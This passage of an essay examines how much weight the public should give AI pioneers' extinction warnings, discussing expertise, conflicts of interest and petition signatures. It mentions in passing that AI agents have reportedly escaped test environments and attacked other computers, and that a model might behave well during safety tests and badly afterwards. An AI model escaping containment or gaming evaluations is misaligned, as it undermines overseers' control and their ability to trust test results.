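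The awards recognise past research, and the committees did not assess the winners on forecasting or treaties. Goldman allows for a weaker sense of "expert", meaning someone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate but may not have the right answers. Because superintelligence does not exist, nobody can yet demonstrate the right answer about it, so this weaker expertise is the most a layperson can look for. A Turing Award does not guarantee even that, because a scientist can win one without reading anything about AI safety.

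Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, uses this point against the sceptics, arguing that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and are no more experts on safety than a software developer is automatically an expert on computer security. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, calls such sceptics the "wrong experts". His argument applies just as well to Hinton and Bengio, who spent most of their careers on making networks work. Some sceptics argue instead that many safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that people who write code have blind spots of their own, and that someone who can't program may still understand the harm a program does. Each side can use such arguments to disqualify almost everyone on the other, so it is more useful to ask which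 parts of the dispute a given career prepares someone to judge.

### What a career in machine learning covers

The campaigners' case for limits depends on claims about how networks learn, how fast AI will become more capable, how companies and governments will behave, and which policies would work. Their careers bear most directly on the first of these. Because a network learns from examples, its engineers cannot simply inspect its connections to tell what it will do in a new situation. People with Hinton's and Bengio's background are qualified to judge whether developers can detect an unwanted goal in a network or train it away, but they are not the only authorities. The forum post points out that the researchers who build the newest models know more about the details than the pioneers do. Those are the models that Bengio described to the Security Council.

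Forecasting AI's capabilities takes more than knowledge of machine learning. An AI researcher can judge whether a training method has room to improve, but progress also depends on chips, electricity and investors' willingness to pay, which economists and engineers in those industries understand better. Past success in research is also a weak guide to how well someone forecasts. The pioneers, like nearly everyone else, failed to predict how quickly AI would advance in the years around the release of ChatGPT.

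A career in machine learning teaches little about how institutions and rivals will behave. The danger depends partly on whether a company would switch off a profitable system that had begun to misbehave, and on whether a government would keep a risky one running because it feared a rival's. Historians, economists and scholars of international relations study these decisions. Hinton worked at Google for about ten years and can report what he saw there, but experience at one company doesn't make him an expert on competition between states.

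Choosing a policy takes legal and administrative knowledge that few of the scientists have. Lawyers and regulators know better how companies evade licensing rules, how courts assign liability and what powers inspectors need. But lawyers and regulators still need technical advice. A rule that applies to models above a certain amount of computation is useful only if computation is a fairly good indicator of what a model can do. A licence based on a safety test gives little assurance if a model can behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

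Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity rests partly on what he knows about neural networks and partly on guesses about business and politics, and a listener cannot tell how much each contributes. Someone who trusts him completely on networks should therefore still treat the figure with caution. He and his colleagues would be easier to believe if they gave separate estimates, for instance of the chance that a capable system would resist control and the chance that its owners would fail to stop it.

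### Trespassing on other fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) applies the title phrase to experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds, in a campaign that manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

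For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Some questions, which he calls hybridized, require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether governments should limit frontier AI is one of them. An expert in only one of the fields should become less confident on realising this, unless they have a good defence for staying confident. Ballantyne considers three defences: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that the expert's own evidence settles the question, and that the expert's skills carry over to the other field.

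He thinks these defences rarely succeed. Hinton could not seriously maintain that diplomats know nothing relevant about treaties, or that facts about neural networks settle what China would do. He could more plausibly claim that a brilliant scientist's skills carry over to other fields, but psychologists have found that this depends on how similar the new task is. In one experiment, schoolboys shot a BB gun at a target under water, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In another, people solved a puzzle about medicine and then failed to solve one about war that had the same structure. By this standard, knowledge of neural networks should carry over fairly well to containing AI agents, which is also a software problem, but poorly to arms control.

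Journalists encourage experts to speak outside their fields, because they like to ask famous people broad questions. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a June 2026 interview for Scientific American, Callaway (2026) asked Hinton about the state of American science. Hinton called it dire and blamed President Trump. He has trained graduate students for decades and can speak from experience about what they contribute to research, but his two prizes are not evidence of expertise in national politics.

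The campaigners can reply that they are not trespassing on anyone else's field when they speak about AI risk. Pauling was contradicting doctors, who had a way of testing his claims, but no established discipline has comparable methods for finding out whether people could control machines more capable than themselves. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. His title suggests that a profession may be squatting on a question it has no special right to. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers recognise, but only if they know whom to defer to and take the existing debate seriously.

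That nobody else is an expert either is a good reply when the question is whether future AI will escape control. It is much weaker on treaties, licences and liability, which other people have spent careers studying. Even on control, the lack of experts only prevents LeCun from dismissing Hinton as an outsider, without giving Hinton any special authority over LeCun.

Ballantyne suggests several ways to avoid the problem. Experts can learn the other field, keep to questions within their own, or make their statements conditional. Hinton might say, for example, that if companies keep releasing more capable agents without better containment, more of them will break out, and leave it to others to predict what companies will do. Experts can also have people from the other field work with them and test their answers. The 2024 *Science* paper, whose authors included a historian and a psychologist,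 comes closer to this than a speech by one laureate, provided those two tested the proposals and did not just sign the paper.

### Familiarity with safety research

If AI safety is a subject of its own, it matters how many AI researchers have studied it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew various technical ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people. The table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it.

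| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |

The survey's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

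The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

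Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. To test this, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including an extract from Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the readings had any effect. The test was weak, because the readings took only a few minutes and only 87 people continued past them. The survey also measured knowledge of terms better than knowledge of ideas. Just over half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them must have held the idea without knowing its name.

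The other possible explanation is self-selection. People who already fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers that people who find the fear silly lack. Field's recruitment method made this problem worse. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers among the respondents came through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the work. They numbered about ten at most, but they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of such a weak correlation.

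Self-selection probably explains more of the pattern than ignorance does, although this kind of survey cannot separate the two. Ignorance also does not explain the views of the best-known scientists well. LeCun has argued with safety researchers in public for years, and Bengio, by his own account, knew the arguments for alarm long before he accepted them. For an outsider, the unfamiliarity itself matters more than its link with worry, because a good reputation in machine learning is not evidence that someone has studied the case for or against loss of control. Knowing the safety literature does not make someone an expert on machine learning either, and Field's safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with some technical machine learning concepts.

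### How far to defer

Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. He explained that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he had presented a deeply divided profession as if it held a single view. They accept that officials have good reason to defer to specialists on technical matters, such as whether limits on computing power will hold up progress. But they argue that predictions about how far AI will transform society rest on three questions that science cannot settle:

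- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it if it did;
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology;
- whether innovation will speed up, carry on steadily or stall.

Past forecasts partly support Fisher and Severini. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that the rate of progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis used a curve that levels off to predict that internet use would settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Fisher and Severini also cite Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". They want far more political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history and of technology,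 to join the debate, and they partly blame academics for leaving such questions to the technology industry.

Their argument is stronger against forecasts for the next fifty years than against the warnings of 2026. AI agents have already broken out of test environments, and officials can ask engineers what went wrong. They do not need a theory of history to deal with that. Adams's example also suggests that people who theorise about history would probably not forecast technology any better.

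The forum post deals with the same problem for an individual. Its author wondered whether a friend was right to change his mind about AI risk because of what Hinton said. The post counts the pioneers' persistence with neural networks in their favour and gives less weight to Pearl, whose methods did not lead to today's systems. But it also suggests that the pioneers may have been right for the wrong reason, since they wanted to imitate the brain, whereas the power of neural networks probably comes from the very rich way they represent data. A commenter replied that the pioneers copied the brain because it was so capable, and that they did find capable designs, so their success was hardly an accident.

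The post concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any one expert on AI risk deserves less than an expert on most other subjects. Its reason is that "there are no real experts in this domain", or at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. This rule is reasonable for someone who has heard only Hinton, but it does not help much once they have also heard LeCun, a fellow pioneer who disagrees with him.

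Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that a warning can deserve attention even when experts disagree, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore needs to be much more certain than someone who raises it. Price, a philosopher who used to help run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, compares the AI scientists to the engineers who warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price concedes that those engineers had a clearer claim to expertise, because they had designed the system. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 1%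 chance of an AI catastrophe would be far above that limit.

One objection is that people could use this principle to block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities, including Hinton's, rest partly on guesses about matters outside the experts' own field, so Price's answer depends partly on the authority in question. Price's principle is still a good reason for governments to investigate the warnings and to ask LeCun how he can be so sure. It cannot settle whether they should choose a licensing agency, a treaty or a ban, since each has drawbacks and could fail in its own way.

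## Warnings against one's own interest, and the effect of company ties

Goldman advises looking at an expert's interests, which are usually a reason for distrust, as with drug companies' studies of their own drugs. Interests can also count in a speaker's favour when the speaker gives an against-interest warning, meaning one that loses them money, position or reputation, or condemns their own work. If a car dealer tells a customer not to buy a car, the customer can infer that something is probably wrong with it. Many people interpreted Hinton's warnings in the same way when he left Google to talk about the dangers of AI.

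### Experiments with unexpected speakers

Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview with either a habitual criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official. The speaker argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. When Napolitano argued for leniency, readers' opinions moved slightly the other way, but when he argued for stricter courts, he was as persuasive as the official. Textbooks still cite the result. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, for example, uses it to explain why people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

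Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied what goes on in the listener's mind. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their design. Participants read about a small town whose main employer could either clean up its waste at once and risk financial trouble, or do so gradually and risk permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned whether he had worked with industry or with environmentalists, and some learned whether his audience was company workers or environmentalists and people who lived off tourism. The speech was more persuasive when his past or his audience gave people reason to expect the opposite view.

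The three psychologists distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has distorted what he believes, and reporting bias means that he is unwilling to say what he believes. Participants thought the candidate with an environmentalist past was sincere but one-sided, and the candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. A scientist who leaves a company has one less reason for reporting bias, but keeps any knowledge bias the job created.

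Wood then tested the idea on 288 female students who had already given their opinion on restricting pornography on campus. Each read an interview in which a student called Jim argued against her view. Some had first read Jim's strong opinions on free speech, which made his position on pornography either predictable or surprising, while a control group knew nothing about him. Wood concluded that Jim persuaded more people and seemed less biased when his position was surprising, although one sentence in her results reverses the two groups. The effect on opinion was weak, with only marginally significant differences across the three groups. The difference between the surprising and predictable conditions was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Speaking against expectation may therefore make a speaker little more persuasive than someone with no known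 stake.

Wood's students also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. Wood argues that they had a simple reason to think him unbiased, so they paid less attention to what he said. In an earlier experiment on subjects that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects, Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite. Still, someone who believes Hinton because he left Google may never consider his reasons.

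*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports experiments in which alleging that a scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief in the scientist's claim as much as attacking the evidence did. The result held in a second sample that was closer to the American population. An opponent of AI regulation can therefore weaken belief in Bengio's claims as much by suggesting that he has a financial interest as by disputing his evidence.

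Suspicion is also useful if it leads people to check the evidence. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which a university scientist, an industry lobbyist or a spokesperson for public health insurance argued for or against banning an unhealthy product. The speaker cited a table of figures that contradicted the claim. Being wary of the speaker's interests helped only some people reason better about the figures.

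### What a warning is worth

A listener can calculate how much weight to give a warning that goes against the speaker's own interest. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger from AI at 20%, and an insider with a good deal to lose then warns about it. The chance that the insider would speak up is 50% if the danger is real and only 5% if it is not.

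Of 1,000 hypothetical situations like this, 200 involve a real danger, and the insider warns in 100 of those. The insider also warns in 40 of the 800 safe ones. Of the 140 warnings, 100 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the estimated probability of danger from 20% to about 71%.

Now suppose warnings also help sell the product, so the insider would warn in 30% of the safe situations. There would then be 240 false alarms and the same 100 correct warnings, so a warning would raise the estimate only to about 29%. A warning from a campaigner who would warn in almost any situation would raise it even less.

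| Invented speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Insider whose warnings also sell the product | 0.5 | 0.3 | 29% |
| Campaigner who warns almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.8 | 23% |

How much a listener learns from a warning depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 10 to 1 for the first insider and less than 1.2 to 1 for the campaigner. The campaigner may be honest, and even right, but the listener learns little from a warning that would probably have come anyway. If the first insider says nothing, the estimate should fall to about 12%. If the campaigner fell silent, it should fall further, to about 6%, because it would take a great deal to make such a person stop.

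Nobody can look up the right figures for Hinton or Amodei, and people will tend to choose ones that support what they already believe. A scientist's willingness to lose something by speaking out is also evidence only of sincerity. A scientist who is honestly mistaken will accept that loss just as readily as one who is right, so the chance of a false alarm has to include honest error. For a danger that no one has yet observed, 0.05 is probably too low an estimate of that chance for any scientist.

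### Hinton's departure from Google

In an interview with the New York Times on 1 May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work. The interview could easily make him look like a whistleblower, and he corrected this on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, not to criticise the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He told the BBC that his praise of Google would be more credible now that he no longer worked there. He also said that at 75 it was time to retire.

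In the psychologists' terms, Hinton was dealing with reporting bias. He thought an employee should consider the employer's interests, and he left Google so that he would no longer have to. His departure is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said. He did not accuse Google of silencing him, and his leaving is not evidence of misconduct there.

Hinton probably gave up less by resigning from Google than the story suggests. He was at an age when most people have retired, and Google had paid $44 million for the company he had formed with his two students. A thirty-year-old engineer with a mortgage would give up far more by resigning. Hinton's greater sacrifice was to cast doubt on the work that had made his name, although he still won a Nobel Prize the next year.

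He also planned to keep a financial tie to the industry. At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that same week, he said he would keep his investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. He explained that this was partly because the people there were his friends, and because he expected the models to be useful. The investment compromises his independence, but it also means his warnings go against his financial interest, since strict limits on AI could reduce the investment's value. The same would be true of any Google shares he kept. However, a company's shareholders would gain from a rule that hurt its competitors more than the company itself.

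Some of Hinton's former colleagues were angry about his earlier silence. According to Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, they asked why he had kept quiet when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after writing about harm to marginalised groups, and when employees protested against the company's contracts with the US Department of Defense. Those researchers had lost more by giving a warning than he did. Hinton may have thought their concerns less serious than his own, or he may have felt bound by his job. If his job kept him quiet, the silence of people still working at AI companies is weak evidence about whether their systems are safe.

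### Bengio's regrets and LawZero's money

Bengio was a university professor throughout and had no comparable post to give up. His warnings did some damage to his reputation, though, because they implied that he had misjudged his own field. People seldom volunteer that they were wrong about the subject that made them famous, but Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop, and that he felt "lost" about his life's work. He later also admitted that he had played down the arguments for alarm.

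Such confessions may persuade some audiences more than others. *When research is me-search* reports an experiment on trust in a researcher, Dr Lohr, who studied veganism. When the subject affected Dr Lohr personally, people who liked veganism trusted the researcher more and those who disliked it trusted the researcher less. On average, the personal stake made no difference. Bengio's regrets, and his mention of his grandson at the Security Council, may likewise move listeners who are already worried and make others think he has lost his detachment.

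Bengio's financial position has changed more than Hinton's. LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and a foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Public funding followed, announced on 16 September 2026. The Korea Times reports 300 million Canadian dollars (US$216 million), split between Canada and Germany, while The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) says "up to" that amount. The day before the announcement, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and a week later he addressed the Security Council.

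LawZero aims to build AI that people can trust, so its case for support grows stronger as governments become more afraid of existing systems. Bengio's warnings therefore no longer run against the interest of the organisation he leads. But he gave his first warnings two years before LawZero existed, when they could not bring him funding for it, so they are stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything he has said since. Finding backers for a project that follows from what he already believed is little reason to think he became less sincere.

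The ties to private donors are more complicated. Brownell traced the money behind the 2023 open letters and found that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had supported both organisers, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. It had also funded Russell's research centre at Berkeley and given $30 million to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio told Brownell that he was not affiliated with either organiser and was not an effective altruist. Less than two years later, one of the organisers was among the donors to his non-profit, LawZero.

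Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt were among the investors in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, according to the company's announcement. A critic could say that such donors form a network that pays for alarm, but people with a stake in a frontier AI company do not obviously profit from a ban on superintelligence, and their gifts may simply reflect what they believe. The money is more likely to influence junior researchers than Bengio, who was well known long before LawZero's donors gave him anything. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Brownell that academics always crave funding, and that its abundance had probably influenced some junior researchers' decision to work on AI risk.

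### LeCun, Meta and AMI Labs

Scientists who reassure the public deserve the same scrutiny. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory. He was still the company's chief AI scientist when he told the BBC in June 2023 that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to fear that AI would take over the world. His opinion suited his employer, because Meta was then releasing its models for anyone to download and adapt, a practice that strict licensing could have ended.

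The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's chief scientist would call AI safe with a probability of 0.9 if it were safe and 0.7 if it were not. On hearing this reassurance, the listener who puts the danger at 20% should lower that estimate only to about 16%. LeCun may have excellent arguments, but the public could learn very little from the mere fact that Meta's chief AI scientist was unworried.

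LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and has kept saying the same things, so his Meta salary can't have been his only reason for saying them. But he now has a new interest. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, and it benefits if investors think those models are badly designed. Bengio is in a similar position. Each man leads an organisation whose appeal depends on the faults of existing systems, and each offers a better design. LeCun concludes that engineers will fix the faults, while Bengio concludes that governments must step in before it is too late. Their incentives are so similar that they do little to explain this disagreement.

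### When companies sound the alarm

In early September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the development of advanced AI. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him, as The News International reported. Many people do not see his call as a warning against his own interest, for two different reasons, even though his company develops advanced AI itself.

Some suspect that the warnings are marketing. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors and to customers who want the most capable system. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. A licence or a safety test costs roughly the same for every developer, so OpenAI can afford one more easily than a start-up can. Developers who give their models away have a further problem, because they cannot recall a model once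 people have downloaded it.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the best-known version of the second charge in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists used this fear to argue for damaging laws. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of much the same thing that month. Ng has interests of his own, because he runs a fund that sets up AI companies, and start-ups often rely on open models.

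Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. This is a persuasive defence of his sincerity, but it does not show that companies make no use of his warnings. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this general pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly agreed because they could then sell their own. The Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether drink was harmful.

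In 2024 California legislators considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have spared most start-ups. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic offered only cautious approval after legislators had amended it. The companies' response is hard to reconcile both with Ng's theory of regulatory capture, which implies that the largest companies should welcome regulation, and with the view that their general warnings prove they want to be restrained.

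At the Security Council, Bengio appealed to independent experts to answer the suspicion that the companies' warnings are marketing. This was the right kind of answer, because if outsiders have confirmed that agents escaped and attacked other computers, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI gained or lost by saying so. But outsiders can confirm only what has already happened, not an executive's prediction that future systems will be far more dangerous.

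Bengio has also defended the companies by telling The Guardian that a slowdown would "cost them financially", according to The News International. It would, but calling for one costs almost nothing, and Amodei's call would cost Anthropic money only if the company acted on it. A joint slowdown might also suit the leading companies by holding back their rivals. Bengio seemed to recognise this at the UN, where he told the Council that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and that "They can" do so.

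Bengio is not entirely consistent about how far to trust the companies. In the AFP interview that The Korea Times carried, he treated their alarm as evidence, remarking that there was a reason they said development was going too fast. Eight days later, he put "true scientific independence from the companies" first among the remedies he proposed to the Council. The companies' statements can still be useful, but they are weaker evidence than his tone in the interview implied.

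Admitting a fault can also be good tactics. In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), Kipling Williams, a psychologist who studies persuasion in court, describes how defence lawyers weaken the worst evidence against their client by raising it before the prosecution can, which lawyers call stealing thunder. An AI company that expects the press to find out about a security failure has the same reason to announce it first. The admissions of hacking in the summer of 2026 may have been partly of this kind. But they also gave critics concrete incidents to cite, which a company that only wanted to sound impressive would probably not have done.

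On 18 November 2026, two months after Amodei's call, the signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Signers included Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. Three years earlier, the Center had displayed Amodei's name near the top of its statement on extinction.

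In the same month, Hinton told Channel 4 News in Britain that he approved of Anthropic's warnings. One can agree with both Hinton and Pearl, since a company's warning may be true even if the company is wrong to carry on. But conduct is evidence of belief. If Amodei keeps building, he may think the danger is smaller than he says, or he may think a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. A promise to stop whatever rivals did would have helped listeners tell which, because keeping it would have been expensive. Anthropic withdrew that promise, which made its warnings weaker evidence of what it believes.

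Suspicion of the companies can also extend to scientists who have no connection with them. On 14 September, two days before Hinton briefed senators, Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", a label that covers warnings from retired professors as well as those from chief executives with shares to sell.

### Independence and inside knowledge

Leaving a company makes a scientist easier to believe but, over time, less well informed. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's expertise as the perceived correlation between what the source reports and what turns out to be true, and bias as the expected difference between the two. A listener can correct for a known bias. If a seller always values cars at 10% above their worth, for example, the buyer can work out the real price. An uninformed source's errors have no consistent direction, so the listener can't correct for them.

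A biased insider can thus be more useful than an independent outsider if the listener knows the direction of the bias. This is hard to know with AI companies, which may play the danger down to avoid regulation or play it up to impress investors. Someone listening to Amodei cannot tell whether to adjust his estimate of the danger up or down.

Hinton's inside knowledge dates from 2023, before the agents that now worry him existed. For newer systems, he relies on published work and on people who still have access. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that this echoed a comment by one of Anthropic's leading safety scientists the day before. Hinton has himself put the risk at 10% to 20%, so he was not just repeating a company's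 figure. But when an independent scientist endorses an insider's number, he lends it his reputation without necessarily adding any information.

Paul Christiano, by contrast, announced his warning while joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, as Semafor reported. He was a co-author, with Amodei, of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, and had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control irreversibly and very soon. Because this contradicts his earlier view, his warning is more informative than one from someone who was always pessimistic. It also explained his choice of job, so giving it required no great sacrifice. He may now learn things that Hinton cannot, but the public will have to ask what OpenAI allows him to say.

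Engineers who resign from frontier companies and say why come closest to the first insider in the table. Several did so in the weeks before Bengio's AFP interview. Their knowledge is recent, and they may give up a great deal of money. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the rule after the report. Such an agreement makes the warnings people still give more credible, but it also keeps the public from hearing others.

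In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. If companies agreed, an engineer could report a danger without resigning first. But the report would then lack the proof of sincerity that a resignation gives, so somebody independent would have to check it, which requires access to the company's systems.

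## Signatures, surveys and the question of expert consensus

Doubts about Hinton's or Bengio's motives matter less if hundreds of other scientists, with different employers and donors, have reached the same conclusion. Campaigners therefore publicise how many people have signed their letters, and officials sometimes conclude that the experts agree, as Guterres did in 2023. But experts have reached a consensus only when the great majority of those competent to judge a question give the same answer, and establishing that requires asking experts who did not sign.

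### Names without a denominator

The containment letter of October 2026 has 420 signers. Working out what share of experts they represent would require knowing how many people the organisers approached, how many refused and how many other experts never heard of the letter. Organisers of open letters rarely publish such figures. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The 420 signers would be about 0.25% of that number even if all of them were AI researchers, and some work on computer security instead.

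People who did not sign the letter do not necessarily disagree with it. Most probably never saw it, and others may agree with it but dislike petitions or worry about their employer's reaction. A long list of signatures can also represent a minority view. The Oregon Petition, which opponents of climate policy began circulating in 1998, eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures from Americans who said they had degrees in science or related subjects. Surveys of climate scientists meanwhile found overwhelming agreement that people were warming the planet.

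People who sign the same statement do not necessarily share the same fear. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to a blogger who writes about AI risk, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI is dangerous but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In November 2026 he signed the statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", alongside safety researchers who are presumably much more frightened than he is.

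### How 400 opinions can count as five

Even if every competent scientist signed, their signatures would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, because the signers have read the same papers, studied with the same teachers and listened to one another. Statisticians use a simple formula to correct for a similar problem when they survey several members of one household.

Suppose that n people each estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Each estimate contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the average estimate is then

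σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m people's estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 400 signers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 400 / (1 + 399 × 0.2) = 400 / 80.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions among 400 signers |
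|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Collecting more signatures adds little, because m, the equivalent number of independent signers, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between signers' judgments. If r is 0.2, the 50,000 people who signed the superintelligence statement would count as only five independent signers.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for AI scientists. It also describes their errors, which may be much less alike than their opinions. Two astronomers who calculate an eclipse correctly will agree completely without sharing any error. The outcome of AI is still unknown, so nobody can yet tell how much of the signers' agreement comes from shared knowledge and how much from shared mistakes. The same doubt applies to agreement among sceptics who learned their scepticism from LeCun.

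Experts also revise their estimates after hearing from one another. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%. He usually gives a lower figure in public, 10% to 20%, because he adjusts for the views of colleagues who worry less. The adjustment is sensible, but anyone who averages his public figure with his colleagues' figures counts their opinions twice.

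The formula also assumes that nobody picked the n people for their opinions. Organisers of a letter pick signers who agree with it, so the signers' agreement would not show what the field thinks, even if they were independent of one another.

### The 2023 survey by AI Impacts

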